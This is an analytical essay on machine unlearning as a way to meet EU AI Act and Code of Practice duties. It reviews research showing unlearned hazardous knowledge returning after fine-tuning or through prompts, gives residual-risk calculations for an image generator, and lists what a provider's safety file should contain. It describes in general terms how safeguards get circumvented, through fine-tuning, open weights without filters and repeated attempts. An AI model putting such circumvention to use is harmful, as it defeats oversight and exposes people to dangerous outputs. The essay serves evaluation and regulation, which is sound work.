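Much of this argument comes from Bogen and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The RMU experiments are better evidence because they showed both the collateral damage and the return of the hazardous knowledge.

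Marino and colleagues conclude that researchers should close these gaps and that lawmakers should explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. Endorsement seems premature because it could lead providers to treat using an unlearning method as proof that it worked, when such methods range from nearly useless to fairly effective. Neither the final Code nor the 2026 amendments, both written after the paper, name unlearning among their examples.

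### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues are more sceptical and conclude that unlearning is not a general solution for controlling what a generative model does, because of five mismatches between what the methods do and what people want from them. Each mismatch has different consequences under the Act.

Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data, because the information may still be in the weights. This matters most where a rule concerns the data itself, as the copyright rules do. Articles 9 and 55 are mainly about harm, so suppression may be enough for them. Bogen and colleagues accept that this could depend on whether someone needs an unusual or hostile method to extract the information.

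Removing training data does not guarantee that a model stops producing related outputs. For example, a model could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry without having seen any of them. A provider can therefore delete every document it has listed for removal and still have a risk to manage.

Most tests of unlearning measure only a model's outputs, which depend on the prompt as well as the weights. A user can put the deleted information back into the prompt, and a model that passes when tested alone may fail once it has a search tool. The Code partly addresses this, because signatories should also consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

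People can use a model's harmless outputs to do harm. Somebody who already has a recipe for a poison may need only one harmless-looking explanation of a chemical reaction. A system that suggests molecules for new drugs is meant to reduce the expertise its users need, which could also help a poisoner. This problem applies equally to filters, refusals and access controls, so it is a reason not to rely on any technical measure alone, rather than an argument against unlearning in particular.

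Unlearning can also unintentionally affect a model's other knowledge. How serious the effects are depends on the method and the subject, and a provider can measure at least some of them.

Together, the five points show that unlearning alone can't guarantee compliance. It may still be useful as one measure among several, and Article 9 and the Code both allow a combination. Bogen and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a general-purpose model that does "everything but X", which they compare to the hope for a computer that runs every program except the illegal ones. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are the best evidence against so broad a doubt, but they lacked knowledge of only one precise, factual subject and could still use hazardous information from a prompt.

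Since unlearning is unlikely to work perfectly, Bogen and colleagues propose that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. A company might have to remove specified data and suppress related outputs. If it did so properly but an output still resembled the deleted material, regulators would look at how the company remedied the problem rather than seek massive fines.

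This seems fair as a rule for penalties, because a company that faces the same fine whatever it does has little reason to try. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release a model, because a developer could apply a well-known method carefully, document every step and still have a model that reveals the knowledge after ten unrelated examples. EU law also sets requirements for the result, so effort alone is not enough. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and signatories of the Code may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they have to add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or recall the model.

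### Calculating the residual risk

Suppose that a company hosts an image generator from which it has erased nudity, and that users make a million requests a month for undressed pictures of real people. The figures here are invented. If the edited model complies with 1 percent of the requests, it makes 10,000 pictures. The company also has a filter that checks finished pictures and misses 5 percent of the ones it should block. If the two safeguards fail independently, 500 pictures reach users:

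1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500

It is optimistic to assume that the erasure and the filter fail independently. The requests that get past the erasure are probably unusual, and the pictures they produce may be too, which would make them harder for the filter to recognise. If the filter misses 40 percent of these 10,000 pictures, 4,000 get through. In the worst case, the filter adds nothing. For example, if the unedited model would have complied with 800,000 requests, a filter with a 5 percent miss rate would have let 40,000 of those pictures through, and all 10,000 that survive the erasure could be among them. To find the filter's miss rate after erasure, the company has to test it on pictures from the edited model, not the original.

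If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, and the figure returns to 10,000 pictures per million requests. The 1 percent rate may not hold either, because it describes the model before fine-tuning. If a little training raised the rate to 60 percent, a million requests would produce 600,000 pictures.

The average also does not show what one determined person can do. At 1 percent per attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. With the independent filter, the chance is about 5 percent after 100 attempts and 39 percent after 1,000. The provider of a hosted service can notice and block a user who makes 1,000 such requests, but nobody monitors requests to a downloaded model.

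The acceptable number of outputs depends on the harm they could cause. Each of the 500 pictures could have a victim, so the total matters. For instructions that would make a biological weapon much easier to build, one success might be enough to do serious damage, so the company should look at the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds even once.

### What the provider's file should contain

Neither Article 9 nor the Code prescribes a file for unlearning. But before releasing each model, signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a report that describes every safety measure and its limits. A useful file on unlearning, based on the Code and the experiments, would have six parts.

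The file should begin by defining the target. "Nudity" is too vague, since the usual detector also counts feet and armpits. An image provider could use the list of intimate parts in the EU ban and say whether swimwear counts. The provider should also state whether the aim is removal or suppression, and include the forget set or, if there isn't one, explain how it chose the words or pictures it used.

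Every result needs a reference model. The best is one retrained without the material, if the provider can afford it. Otherwise, the provider can use a similar model that was never trained on the material, such as a smaller one trained on filtered data, and explain how the two differ. The file should also give results for the unedited model. UCE's erasure score for styles on Flux, for example, was about what the unedited model would have scored.

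The Code uses the similar term "safe reference model" for a different purpose. It means a model whose systemic risk is already acceptable or that was on the market before the Code. A new model can qualify for lighter duties if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. An unlearned model could score very low and then recover the removed capability within a few hundred steps of training, so a provider should test whether the low score lasts before claiming lighter duties for it.

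The tests should include reworded prompts, other languages, information supplied in the prompt and, for image editors, photographs. The Code requires signatories to match the skill of likely misusers and to test safeguards by fine-tuning as well as by prompting. For unlearning, that means fine-tuning the model on harmless text, on related text and on the hazardous material itself, and giving the reference model the same training each time. The file should show how much of the unlearned material returns at each stage and how much data and computation that took, not just one result from the end of a short run.

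A small test can also miss rare failures. If the company sends 1,000 requests and sees no forbidden pictures, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 pictures per million requests. Outside testers should repeat the tests, because developers have often reported much more resistance than others found. Under the Code, signatories normally have to commission independent evaluations, and after release they must give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing that version with the released one shows how much the unlearning contributes.

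Tests for collateral damage need to cover the legitimate subjects closest to what was unlearned, such as virology for biological weapons or look-alike objects for a picture concept, because losses there are hard to see in an overall average. In a high-risk system, the damage may itself break the law, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A hospital system that had unlearned too much about viruses could become more dangerous to patients even as it became harder to misuse.

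The file should give a range for the residual risk both with and without the filter, and state how far the safeguards' failures overlap. For an open-weight model, only the range without the filter is relevant. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards, so the file should state the size of the margin, who judged the remaining risk acceptable, and why.

Last, it should state what would make the provider test again. Signatories already have to state the conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For unlearning, these could include a newly published recovery method, further fine-tuning, compression of the weights, a new search tool, a leak, or a plan to publish the weights. User reports of the forbidden content should also count.

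If the provider changes the model itself, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The provider must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model's abilities haven't changed. That exception is a poor fit for unlearning, because a new attack can invalidate the old result even if the model hasn't changed. However, the Code requires an earlier update when better testing methods materially undermine the assessment, so a provider that relies on unlearning has to keep following the research on how to undo it.
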